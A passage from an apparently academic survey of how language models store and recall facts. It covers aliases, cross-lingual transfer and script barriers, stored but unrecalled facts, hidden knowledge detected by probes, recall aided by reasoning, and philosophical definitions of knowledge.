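This resembles having a word on the tip of one's tongue, the experience that motivated the study. Cárdenas Piepereit limits the comparison to the pattern of failing to name an object but succeeding at a related task. The study did not measure any feeling of knowing the word or test whether the models had partial access to it, such as its first letter. Cárdenas Piepereit does not claim that models and people share a mechanism.

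### Separate facts or a shared one

The evidence favours something between a model storing a separate fact for each name and storing one fact that it can recall from any name. The frequency results suggest that text about an entity under its other names helps, which it should not do if the facts were separate. But if every name led to the same fact, Pythia-12B should not have lost 40% of its right answers when the name changed.

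Someone who thinks there is a single fact could reply that the model stores it once but fails to retrieve it when given an unfamiliar name. This fits Geva and colleagues' account, in which a model gathers a subject's attributes at the last token of its name. The model may gather many attributes for "David Guetta", including "DJ", but few for "Jack Back".

We could test this reply by asking for several facts under each name. If the model lacks only the link between "Jack Back" and Guetta, it should fail on his occupation, birthplace and nationality, and a prompt that says who Jack Back is should let it answer all three. If the model has instead linked some facts to particular names, it should recall some facts under "Jack Back" and miss others. Nishida and colleagues compared names one fact at a time, so their results are compatible with both explanations.

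## A fact learned in one language and asked for in another

Tobias Meister usually voices Brad Pitt in the German versions of Pitt's films. People have written about this mostly in German, so a language model probably learned it from German text. A Hindi question about it shares almost no words with that text, and even Brad Pitt's name is written differently. The model can answer only if it connects the Hindi question with what it learned in German.

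### Transfer and consistency

Cross-lingual transfer means answering in one language from a fact learned in another. Cross-lingual consistency means giving the same answer in different languages, even if it is wrong, as when a model names Toronto as Canada's capital in every language. Consistency doesn't prove transfer, because a model that names Tokyo as Japan's capital in English, French and Japanese may have learned the fact separately in each language. To measure transfer, researchers need facts that a model could have learned in only one language.

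Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025), in *ECLeKTic*, took such facts from Wikipedia articles that exist in only one of 12 languages. They used 384 questions, each translated from its source language into the other 11, and calculated two scores. The overall score is the share of cases in which the model is right in both the source language and the language of the question. The transfer score leaves out questions that the model got wrong in the source language:

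$$\text{transfer}=\frac{\text{right in both languages}}{\text{right in the source language}}.$$

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right in German, and 30 of those 50 right in Hindi as well. Its overall score is 30% (30 of 100) and its transfer score is 60% (30 of 50). A second model gets 10 right in German and 8 of those right in Hindi, so it scores 8% overall and 80% for transfer. The second model has a higher transfer score even though it answers far fewer questions correctly.

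Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro had the best overall score in early 2025, at 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65%. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the transfer score levelled off at about 14 billion parameters while the overall score kept rising, so the larger models improved mainly by knowing more facts in the source language. These scores may overstate transfer, because a fact without a Hindi Wikipedia article can still appear elsewhere in Hindi.

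Consistency is easier to measure but harder to interpret. Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, repeatedly asked four models, including Gemma 3 12B and Llama 4 Maverick, the same questions in six languages. The distributions of answers differed least for capitals and most for people's occupations (average distances of 0.13 and 0.41, where 0 means identical). But many people have several occupations, so two different answers can both be right. When Manev told Gemma in English to answer from the perspective of a German or Bulgarian person, its answers became more like those it gave in that language. In such cases, the model could give either answer, and the language affected which one it gave.

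### Invented facts in two languages

With ordinary training data, nobody can be sure which languages a model saw a fact in. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, solved this by training models from scratch on text containing 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. The text was half English and half Arabic. Each fact appeared in 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 documents in each language, with varied wording. The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions.

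They then estimated how much each document about a fact helped. For questions in language A, they fitted the equation

$$\mathrm{acc}_A=\alpha+\beta_A N_A+\beta_B N_B+\varepsilon,$$

where $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the numbers of documents about the fact in each language, and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The score for transfer from B to A is

$$100\times\frac{\beta_B}{\beta_A}.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each Arabic document raises accuracy on the Arabic questions by 0.04 percentage points and each English document raises it by 0.01. The score from English to Arabic is then 100 × 0.01/0.04 = 25%, so four English documents help as much as one Arabic document. If the score from Arabic to English is 15%, the model's overall score is the average, 20%. A score of 100% would mean that documents in either language helped equally.

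The actual score was 0.9% for a model with 360 million parameters, which means that, on average, it would take more than 100 documents in the other language to match one in the language of the question. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 5.9%, or about 17 documents to one. These conversions are rough because the equation assumes that every document helps equally, whereas later ones add less. An English–Russian model with 360 million parameters scored 1.9%.

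The small English–Arabic model predicted text slightly better than models trained on only one half of the data. So learning each language helped it with the other, though hardly any facts carried over between them.

Two common remedies helped little. Replacing some words in the training text with their translations raised the small model's score to only 2.2%. Training the model to give matching passages similar hidden states raised the score to only 2.5%.

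### Two copies of English

English and Arabic differ in grammar, script and many other ways, any of which might block transfer. To rule out these differences, Gaber and colleagues trained models on two copies of English. They doubled the vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so that token $t$ in the first copy became token $t+V$ in the second. The copies therefore served as two languages with the same grammar and meanings but no tokens in common.

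Transfer disappeared, with scores of −2.6% for the small model and −1.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model. The negative values reflect noise in the estimates. Even when both copies contained the same documents apart from the invented facts, the score was −0.1%.

The model had nevertheless learned much the same structure twice. The tokens' starting vectors formed similar patterns in both copies, and a linear transformation could largely align them, but the model had not placed matching tokens near each other. In Newman's terms, a function paired the members of one system with those of the other, but the model didn't use it. It could learn how "company", "sells" and "bicycles" relate to one another in each copy without connecting the two words for "company", so similar structure alone did not link the facts.

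The two copies of English shared no tokens, which makes this setup harsher than that of most multilingual models. Ordinary web text contains translations, borrowed words, numerals and names that appear in several languages, which may explain why Dumas and colleagues found shared representations of concepts in models such as Llama 2.

Gaber and colleagues then forced each pair of matching tokens to share part of their starting vectors. With 20% shared, the transfer score was 8.6%. With 50% shared, it was 82.7%, and it approached 100% as the share became complete. When they instead gave matching tokens identical vectors at the start but let training change them, the score was 78.6%, so training had weakened the link between the tokens.

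### Arabic in English words

Gaber and colleagues tried the same idea on real languages. They replaced each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary but kept the Arabic word order and grammar. A sentence about languages failing to share knowledge became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". They did the same with Russian.

| Languages | Parameters | Score with ordinary text | Score with word-by-word translation |
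|---|---|---|---|
| English–Arabic | 360 million | 0.9% | 12.6% |
| English–Arabic | 7 billion | 5.9% | 12.5% |
| English–Russian | 360 million | 1.9% | 23.3% |

The meanings of the shared tokens mattered. When the researchers shuffled the dictionary, so that it replaced Arabic words with unrelated English ones, the small English–Arabic model scored only 3.0%. When they spelled the Arabic words in Latin letters instead, it scored −0.3%.

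Gaber and colleagues call separate tokens a fundamental barrier to sharing knowledge. The experiment with two copies of English supports this, since the copies differed only in their tokens. Separate tokens can only be part of the explanation between real languages, because even after the translation, an Arabic or English document was worth only about an eighth of one in the language of the question. The larger model also gained less from the translation than the small one, because its score with ordinary text was already higher. With only two sizes tested, we can't tell whether this gain would vanish in much larger models.

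### Removing facts from Persian text

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) used real entities instead of invented ones. They removed material about 500 facts from a set of Persian text, then trained an English model with 572 million parameters further on what remained. If the model could then answer questions about those facts in Persian, it had probably learned them in English.

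The model chose between the right answer and four similar wrong ones, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For a capital, the wrong answers included the country's largest other city and the capitals of its neighbours, which made general associations less useful.

| Persian training text | Right answers in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name both the subject and the answer | 40.0% |
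| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% |
| With sentences about the subject replaced by neutral ones | 28.0% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

Removing every sentence about the subject lowered the model's score by 14 percentage points, while removing a similar amount of other text did not lower it. Removing only the sentences that stated the two names together was not enough, probably because the model could still connect names from neighbouring sentences.

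The 32.4% is only 6.4 points above the score of the model with no Persian training, so there was little transfer, though there does seem to have been some. With all sentences about the subjects removed, the model was right in Persian on 39.9% of the facts it got right in English, but on only 24.4% of those it got wrong in English. In the model without Persian training, the two figures were much closer (27.5% and 24.1%), so the difference is unlikely to be only because some facts are easier in any language.

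Transfer depended on how often the subject appeared in the English text. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions stayed near the baseline, while those about subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions reached 46% to 51%. This put Persian subjects at a disadvantage, since half of them had fewer than about 300 mentions.

The neutral sentences gave the subject's Persian name without the fact, and training on them made the model's answers worse. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model may have formed a shallow Persian representation of the entity, separate from what it had learned in English. The sentences were also repetitive, which may have harmed training in general. Either way, becoming familiar with the Persian name did not lead the model to connect it to the facts it had learned in English.

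### The script barrier

Larger models also have trouble when the script changes. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) tested five open reasoning models, with about 30 to 235 billion parameters, on ECLeKTic and a similar benchmark, MultiLoKo. They compared several possible causes of failure in one regression, which controlled for differences between the models, the difficulty of questions from each source language, and how well each model understood written passages in the language of the question.

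A model was 12.1 percentage points more likely to answer correctly on ECLeKTic, and 13.3 on MultiLoKo, if the source language and the language of the question shared a script. Once script was taken into account, it made no significant difference whether the two languages belonged to the same family, or whether the question was in the source language itself or another language in the same script. Goldman and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in Gemini 2.0 Pro, which transferred facts between Indonesian and European languages about as well as among the European languages.

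Models can score differently on the same questions even in languages that share a script. In *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, Mosolova and Seddah (2026) gave 30 open models the same quiz questions in six European languages, all written in Latin letters. Average accuracy was 51% in English and French but 45% in Dutch. Bandarkar and colleagues' regression would attribute some of this difference to how well the models understand Dutch, a separate factor from script.

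Names are one reason why script matters. Bandarkar and colleagues made three of the models begin their reasoning with the main entity's name in the source language. Compared with a similar opening that left out the name, this raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by an average of 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. For the largest Qwen3 model, accuracy rose from 26.1% to 28.6% across scripts and stayed at 32.7% within a script, which closed more than a third of the gap between them.

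Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, report a larger effect in Gemini 2.0 models. They put the source-language names into the translated questions, which closed 60% to 70% of the gap. The models and methods both differed, so the two results are hard to compare. Goldman and colleagues also improved transfer by giving Gemini 2.0 Flash the title of the source article, but a title can give away the answer. For example, the source article for the Brad Pitt question is the one about Tobias Meister.

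The regression alone can't show that script causes the failures, because translators may disagree about how to spell a rare name in another script. The experiments with original names are better evidence, although they too may work partly by correcting an unclear translation. An unfamiliar spelling also doesn't always prevent a model from recalling a fact. Piratla and colleagues found that models could answer a question about the Indian site Pavagadh in almost every language, although its name appears on the web only in Hindi, English and Korean.

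### Matching entities across languages

If names are the problem, a model that can translate an entity's name should recall facts about it more consistently across languages. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, using 2,619 facts in 17 languages and 12 open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters. They asked each model to translate the names of each fact's subject and object, and separately to recall the fact. Models recalled facts more consistently between languages whose names they could translate well, with a correlation above 0.7 for subjects and above 0.5 for objects.

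Their measure of consistency counts only right answers, so giving the same wrong answer in two languages doesn't count as consistent. For each pair of languages, it divides the number of facts recalled in both by the number recalled in at least one. If a model recalls 40 facts in both French and Japanese, 20 only in French and 10 only in Japanese, its consistency is 40/70, or 57%.

Being able to translate the names was often not enough for a model to recall the fact in both languages. Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B could translate at least one of the names in at least one direction in over 99% of cases, but recalled the fact in both languages in only 64% and 60%, respectively. When a model could translate neither name, it recalled the fact in both languages less than 10% of the time. This could mean recall depends on matching the entities across languages, but facts about obscure entities are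 also harder to recall in any language.

Liu, Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence by adding the subject's English name in brackets after its name in the language of the question. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 71% to 76% and its consistency from 74% to 82%. The gains were larger in OLMo 2 13B, a model trained mainly on English, whose accuracy rose from 43% to 56%. The model could therefore recall many of the facts when given the English name. Part of the difficulty seems to come from the entity's name rather than the relation, as with Wu, Das and colleagues' invented facts.

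### Variable answers

Piratla and colleagues explain the gap differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 1992 when asked in Hindi what year the organisation Kreeda Bharti was established. In Hebrew it often gave other years, but these were scattered around 1992. Piratla and colleagues argue that if the model couldn't retrieve the fact from Hebrew, its answers would not have centred on that year. They conclude that it had the right answer but was less confident in Hebrew.

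The two explanations predict different results when the model answers the same question many times. Suppose that in Hebrew it gives the correct answer, "1992", 40% of the time and spreads its other answers over many years. A single answer is usually wrong, but the most common one is right. If it instead answers "1986" most often, asking more times will not correct the error.

Piratla and colleagues collected ten answers to each question from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They converted the answers into vectors and compared the average in the source language with the average in the other languages. The averages moved closer together as the researchers included more answers. For about 90% of ECLeKTic questions, the averages ended up roughly as close as correct answers in different languages usually are. A model's most common answers also agreed more often across languages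 when it was confident in the source language.

An average can be right even when the most common answer is wrong. For the Kreeda Bharti question, Gemini's answers averaged 1991.7 under normal sampling. When the researchers set it to choose the most probable token each time, its answer was always "1986". They attribute this to a bias caused by the setting. But a model that knew only the organisation's approximate age could also produce years centred on the early 1990s.

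They also reduced the gap by adding five translations of the question to the prompt. The share of cases in which GPT-5 was right in both languages rose from 50.9% to 54.8%, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. They left out translations in the source language's script so that the original name could not appear in them. But other translations may contain a spelling that the model recognises better, so the gain may not come only from steadier answers.

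The variance account describes many of the errors, but Piratla and colleagues leave open why answers vary more in some languages. A weak connection between a name and its entity could be one cause, which would explain why supplying the original name helps so much. The variance account is harder to reconcile with the near-total separation in Gaber and colleagues' models. But Gemini is much more capable than those models, and its training data may have included some of the ECLeKTic facts in several languages.

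### The gap in recent models

Models tested in 2026 still showed a considerable gap. In Bandarkar and colleagues' results for ECLeKTic, three models with over 100 billion parameters did 6 to 7 points worse when the question was in a different script from the source language. Even when the scripts matched, their accuracy was only 25% to 33%, because many of the facts are obscure.

The same researchers counted the inconsistencies question by question in *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026). GLM-4.5-Air, one of those three models, answered only 9 of 383 ECLeKTic questions correctly in all 12 languages. It got 172 wrong in every language and 202 right in only some. Those 202 questions show that a wrong answer in one language is poor evidence that the model lacks the fact. They don't all show failed transfer, since the model's answers also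 vary when a question is repeated in the same language.

Strong models have much less trouble when the fact is in the prompt. In *Where's Waldo?*, Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in another language. Only the second contained the fact. GPT-5.5 and four other large models did about equally well whether the question was in English or in the other language. Three open models with 8 billion parameters did 12 to 18 points worse when the question was in English. So the larger models can read a fact in Korean and state it in English, and their remaining difficulty is mostly in recalling it from their weights.

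Consistency can fail even then. When Ki and colleagues made the two articles contradict each other, models tended to follow the one in the question's language. The same question could therefore get different answers in English and Korean, although the model was given both articles each time.

These tests of recall don't include the strongest models of late 2026, which may have a smaller gap.

### Training for consistency

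*PolyFact* compares four ways of training models to answer more consistently in 12 languages. It uses two open models with 7 billion parameters each: OLMo 2, which was trained mainly on English, and the more multilingual Qwen 2.5. Before this training, OLMo 2 met the strict standard of choosing the right option in all 12 languages for 1.7% of facts, and Qwen 2.5 did so for 5.3%.

The table shows the percentage-point change in that measure and in open-ended recall, where the model gets no options. The recall figures cover ten languages that were not part of the training.

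| Training method | OLMo 2: right in all 12 | OLMo 2: recall in new languages | Qwen 2.5: right in all 12 | Qwen 2.5: recall in new languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practise the right answers in each language | +0.1 | −0.3 | +3.4 | +4.1 |
| Match the probabilities of answers across languages | +4.7 | +4.0 | +6.5 | +0.1 |
| Follow the model's own behaviour in English | +2.6 | +8.9 | +1.6 | +3.2 |
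| Reward right answers, with a bonus for all 12 | +0.2 | +5.9 | +2.4 | +8.2 |

Training on the right answers raised OLMo 2's accuracy on the multiple-choice test by about 4 points but left consistency almost unchanged. The model seems to have improved in each language separately. Training to match probabilities improved consistency most in both models but barely helped Qwen 2.5 produce answers in new languages. It may have taught the model to choose more consistently between given options without making the facts easier to recall.

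The gains in new languages suggest that some of these methods improve access to facts the models already have. But even after the most successful training, OLMo 2 was right in all 12 languages for only 6.4% of facts and Qwen 2.5 for 11.8%.

Further training on parallel translations of talks in several languages made open-ended recall worse in both models. In new languages, it fell by 5 points for OLMo 2 and 12 points for Qwen 2.5. OLMo 2's multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, so the training probably disrupted how it produced answers more than what it knew.

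## Facts that are stored but not produced

When a language model answers a question wrongly, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give the example of a model that can't name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The answer is Oasis, and the same model may answer correctly when asked where Oasis first played. For any given question, a fact can be in one of three states:

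| State of the fact | Evidence for it | Weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Absent from the weights | The model fails every test of the fact | A test that nobody has tried might succeed |
| Stored, but out of reach of this question | The model fails this question but passes another test of the same fact | It may have passed the other test by guessing or inference |
| Reached | The model usually answers this question correctly | A name cue or a default answer may have produced the answer |

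Whether a model can retrieve a stored fact depends on the question. The same was true of Elga and Rayo's Jack, who could recall an apartment when given a name but couldn't recall the name when given the apartment.

### Missing storage or failed recall

Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight answers to each question. Two tests measured storage. The model had to complete the Wikipedia passage that contained the fact, or answer a question placed after that passage. Four ordinary questions, two in each direction, measured whether the model knew the fact. If $g(q)$ is the share of right answers to question $q$, then

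$$\text{stored}\iff g(q)>0.5\ \text{for at least one storage test},$$

$$\text{known}\iff g(q)>0.5\ \text{for all four questions}.$$

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of all the facts, and with reasoning they failed to recall 11% to 12%. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were failures to recall something it had stored. Small models stored much less. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.

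Models had trouble with rare facts mainly because they could not recall them. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could recall 63% of the rare ones and 85% of the popular ones without reasoning. Nearly all the models also found reversed questions harder, but not when they could choose from four options.

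The definitions contribute to this gap, since a model needs to pass only one of two tests to count as having stored a fact but all four to count as knowing it. The passages averaged 116 words, so a model might also complete one from memory without having the fact in a form it could use elsewhere. Models see a lot of Wikipedia in training, so they have probably stored fewer facts that appear only in obscure sources.

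*The Cost of Compression* (2026) argues that models make errors on facts they haven't stored, either because the facts were absent from the training text or because the model saw them but could not store them accurately in its limited memory. The theory deals with random facts, which are harder to store than most real ones because they have no pattern to exploit. Still, it shows that a model may not have stored a fact that was in its training text.

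*Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026) also found many errors that failed recall may not explain. When models failed to recall a fact, they passed the matching recognition question in only 37.8% of cases, and some of those passes may have been lucky guesses. Failed recall seems to cause most of the leading models' errors on Wikipedia facts, but for small models and obscure facts, the larger problem is probably that the model never stored the fact.

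Training can also make stored facts harder to recall. In *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026), training a model for a specialised field lowered its score on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended trivia questions, from 65% to 44%. Its scores on two multiple-choice tests stayed the same or improved slightly. Those tests cover different facts from TriviaQA, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that the model still had the facts it could no longer produce.

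### Hidden knowledge

A model's hidden states might distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its output does. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They score many possible answers to a question and calculate how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong one:

$$K=\frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}.$$

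An external score uses only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of producing an answer or of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score can also use hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if an internal score gives a clearly higher average $K$ than every external score.

The table shows three scores from Gemma 2 9B for the question of which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

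| Possible answer | Correct | Probability of producing it | Probability of "True" | Probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| **$K$** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

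The model would usually answer "BMW", although the probe ranks both right answers above all four wrong ones.

Gekhman and colleagues tested Gemma, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used a language model to mark them, and added the right answer if it was missing. The probe gave a higher $K$ than every external score for all three models and all four relations. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than the best external score's. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, which was relatively good at judging answers when asked.

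For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had never produced it. These missing answers limit how much a probe can improve accuracy. Choosing the answer the probe ranked highest among the 1,000 raised accuracy from 21.2% to only 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among them, accuracy would have reached 32.0%.

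### Whether the probe creates the answer

A trained probe might supply information that the model lacks, so Gekhman and colleagues trained theirs on separate questions and made sure that these did not reveal the test facts. The probe could still have learned general signs of a right answer, such as how complete or plausible the answer looks.

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) had small models write the conclusions of logical arguments. They found that ten simple features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted whether a conclusion was right at least as well as probes on the hidden states did.

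They also found that a model's output can contain most of the information that a probe finds. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. The difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" still ranked the conclusions well, with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe. Moving the threshold for "yes" by a constant raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. As in Gopal and colleagues' tests with names, the model's main problem was a misplaced threshold. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the probe ranked the conclusions only slightly better than the output did (0.989 against 0.980).

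A misplaced threshold can't explain the results of *Inside-Out*, because $K$ depends only on the order of the scores. Villuri and colleagues also used logic and maze problems, which don't require the model to recall a fact. Their finding about visible features is more worrying, since a probe could improve the ranking by detecting an answer's form.

Another way to check a probe is to test whether a different model's hidden states work just as well. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question whether a model would answer it correctly. Across all questions, another model's states were often as useful as the model's own. But the three models they compared were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. Where the models differed, a model's own states gave about 5% better predictions for factual questions, but not for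 mathematics. This suggests that the states contain something specific to the model's memory. It doesn't show that they identify the right answer, because the probes predicted only whether the model would succeed.

A probe may also detect an association rather than a fact. A model may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, when he was born in Honolulu, because it has learned a strong link between him and Chicago. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, looked for such errors in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B by blocking attention to the subject's name. They counted a wrong answer as an association error if blocking changed the model's predictions more than it did for the average right answer. About a sixth of Llama's wrong answers were of this kind.

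For Llama, methods of detecting errors had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69 on these answers, where guessing would give 0.5. On the other wrong answers they reached 0.86 to 0.93. Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something, true or not. The probe in *Inside-Out* had a harder task, because it had to rank the right answer above wrong answers that the model was likely to give, such as "BMW". It could still have succeeded on some questions because the right answer had the strongest association with the subject.

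### Recall through reasoning

Reasoning before answering helps models recall even simple facts that don't seem to require it. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied this in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B, which can answer with reasoning switched on or off. They took 1,000 questions each from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions and sampled up to 100 answers per question. With reasoning on, all three models were more likely to produce a right answer, whether they had one attempt or many. The gains were no larger for questions that the test's makers had marked as needing several steps.

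Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% when researchers replaced its reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and 27.9% with its normal reasoning. Writing the phrase once helped less, and results got worse as the repetition went beyond about 2,000 tokens.

The facts that a model mentions while reasoning also help it answer correctly. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a wrong name without reasoning. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and put the facts from that list in the prompt, leaving out the statement that Birendra was the tenth king. The model still answered correctly, but it failed when they replaced the facts with meaningless text of similar length.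 The list may have helped by ruling out the first nine kings, which is closer to elimination than to recall. Across all the tests, though, such facts helped more than meaningless text.

False facts in the model's reasoning can mislead it. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, but only 26.4% were right when at least one was false. Hard questions may cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained between attempts at the same question.

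A sceptic could object that reasoning creates the answer instead of finding it. A model that hadn't stored where Oasis first played could work it out from other facts, since the band came from Manchester and the Boardwalk was a club there that hosted new bands. Calderon and colleagues offer three replies:

- Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that models trained to reason had stored but could not recall directly. For facts they had not stored, the figure was below 20%.
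- The questions were simple, so there was usually no need to derive the answer from other facts.
- Reasoning made these models right more consistently. If it had only made their answers more varied, they would have been right at least once more often, but not more consistently. Step-by-step prompting did have this weaker effect in most of the Gemma 3 models, which had no special training in reasoning.

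Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that the first reply isn't decisive, because a model that hasn't stored a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The experiment with meaningless text rules out written inference, but the model could still use the extra computation to infer the fact without writing out the steps. Overall, the evidence favours recall for most simple facts, though we usually can't tell whether a particular answer was recalled or inferred.

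Training can make this kind of recall more reliable. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found that reasoning models don't reason as well as they can when recalling facts unless prompted to think step by step, and that rewarding right answers can teach them to do better. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) reports that such rewards make models reliably give right answers they previously gave only rarely, without adding new facts. This training works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer, so it probably wouldn't help with the facts that never appeared in 1,000 samples.

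### Reasoning in another language

The language a model reasons in also matters. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on ECLeKTic and on CLIKE, a set of Wikidata facts in 13 languages. CLIKE's facts, unlike ECLeKTic's, appear in Wikipedia in every language tested. The table shows the percentage-point gain over answering directly.

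| Method | CLIKE | ECLeKTic |
|---|---|---|
| Reason in the language of the question | 7 | 6 |
| Reason in English | 12 | 9 |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | 16 | 15 |

On ECLeKTic, letting the model choose the language worked slightly better than telling it the fact's source language (53.1% against 51.0%). Thinking about a fact's origin may bring up related facts, as in the example of the Nepalese kings. But this doesn't explain the gain on CLIKE, where models did equally well when they chose a language without first considering the origin. Changing the language may also help the model past the script barrier by giving it a more familiar spelling of a name.

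To find out whether the gain came from extra computation, Diskind and colleagues counted all the tokens each method used, including those in the prompt. Choosing a language cost about as much as reasoning in the language of the question. They also gave some methods 13 attempts and took the most common answer. The results for CLIKE show that more attempts in the same language were no substitute for changing it:

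| Method | Attempts | Accuracy | Right in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 1 | 54.6% | – |
| Reason in the language of the question | 1 | 62.1% | – |
| Reason in the language of the question | 13 | 61.2% | 76.1% |
| Consider the origin, then choose a language | 1 | 70.4% | – |
| Consider the origin, then choose a language | 13 | 75.0% | 85.7% |
| Reason once in each of 13 languages | 13 | 72.3% | 86.3% |

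### Right in at least one attempt

The last column of the table overstates what the models know, because a model that guesses often enough will eventually be right. If each guess has a probability $p$ of being right and the guesses are independent, the probability of at least one right answer in $k$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that picks at random from 20 plausible cities has a 5% chance of naming the right one in a single attempt, a 49% chance of naming it at least once in 13 attempts, and a chance of over 99% in 100. The extra attempts don't add to its knowledge of the answer, and someone needs the answer key to pick out the right attempt.

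Diskind and colleagues give the same warning about their own figures. Reasoning in all 13 languages could have raised accuracy by 31 points on CLIKE and 44 on ECLeKTic if the models had always chosen the right attempt, but the actual gains were about 18 and 21. On CLIKE, making 13 attempts in the question's own language achieves about two-thirds of the potential gain. Even the remaining third may come partly from guessing, since changing the language probably makes a model's guesses more varied.

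The same caution applies to the results for many attempts in *Thinking to Recall* and to *Inside-Out*, where the models produced at least one right answer to 44% of the questions, but the probe picked a right answer for only 24%. Single-attempt accuracy is better evidence that reasoning or a change of language helps a model reach a fact, and it rose in both cases.

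## Standards for saying that a model knows

Whether a model knows a fact depends on what it can do and on what we mean by "know". Petroni and colleagues counted a model as knowing a fact if it filled in one blank correctly, and later researchers have required more. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues turned to philosophy for better definitions and suggested ways to test models against them. They also asked 100 philosophers and computer scientists which definitions they preferred and whether they thought language models know anything.

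Three cases, simplified from earlier experiments, show how much the choice of standard matters:

- The Guetta case: a model answers "DJ" when asked for David Guetta's occupation, but "actor" when asked about Jack Back, one of his pseudonyms.
- The Japan case: a model has memorised strings such as "Japan X Tokyo" and "Chile X Santiago", where X is a meaningless token. It completes "Japan X" with "Tokyo" but can't answer when asked for Japan's capital.
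- The Marais case: a model correctly answers that Jean Marais's native language was French, but only because "Jean" is a French name.

### True belief and luck

The simplest definition of knowledge is true belief. To apply it to a model, we need some sign of belief, such as giving the same answer to several wordings of a question. The model in the Marais case would then count as knowing that Marais spoke French, since its answer is true and would probably stay the same if the question were reworded. Most philosophers find this definition too weak, because it also counts a confident guess that happens to be right as knowledge.

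The traditional remedy is to require a justification as well. If $B(p)$ means that someone believes $p$ and $J(p)$ that they have a justification for believing it, then

$$K(p)\iff p\wedge B(p)\wedge J(p).$$

In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that someone can have a justified true belief by luck. For example, a person might look at a normally reliable clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago and correctly conclude that it is three o'clock. Their belief is justified and true, but most philosophers would deny that they know the time.

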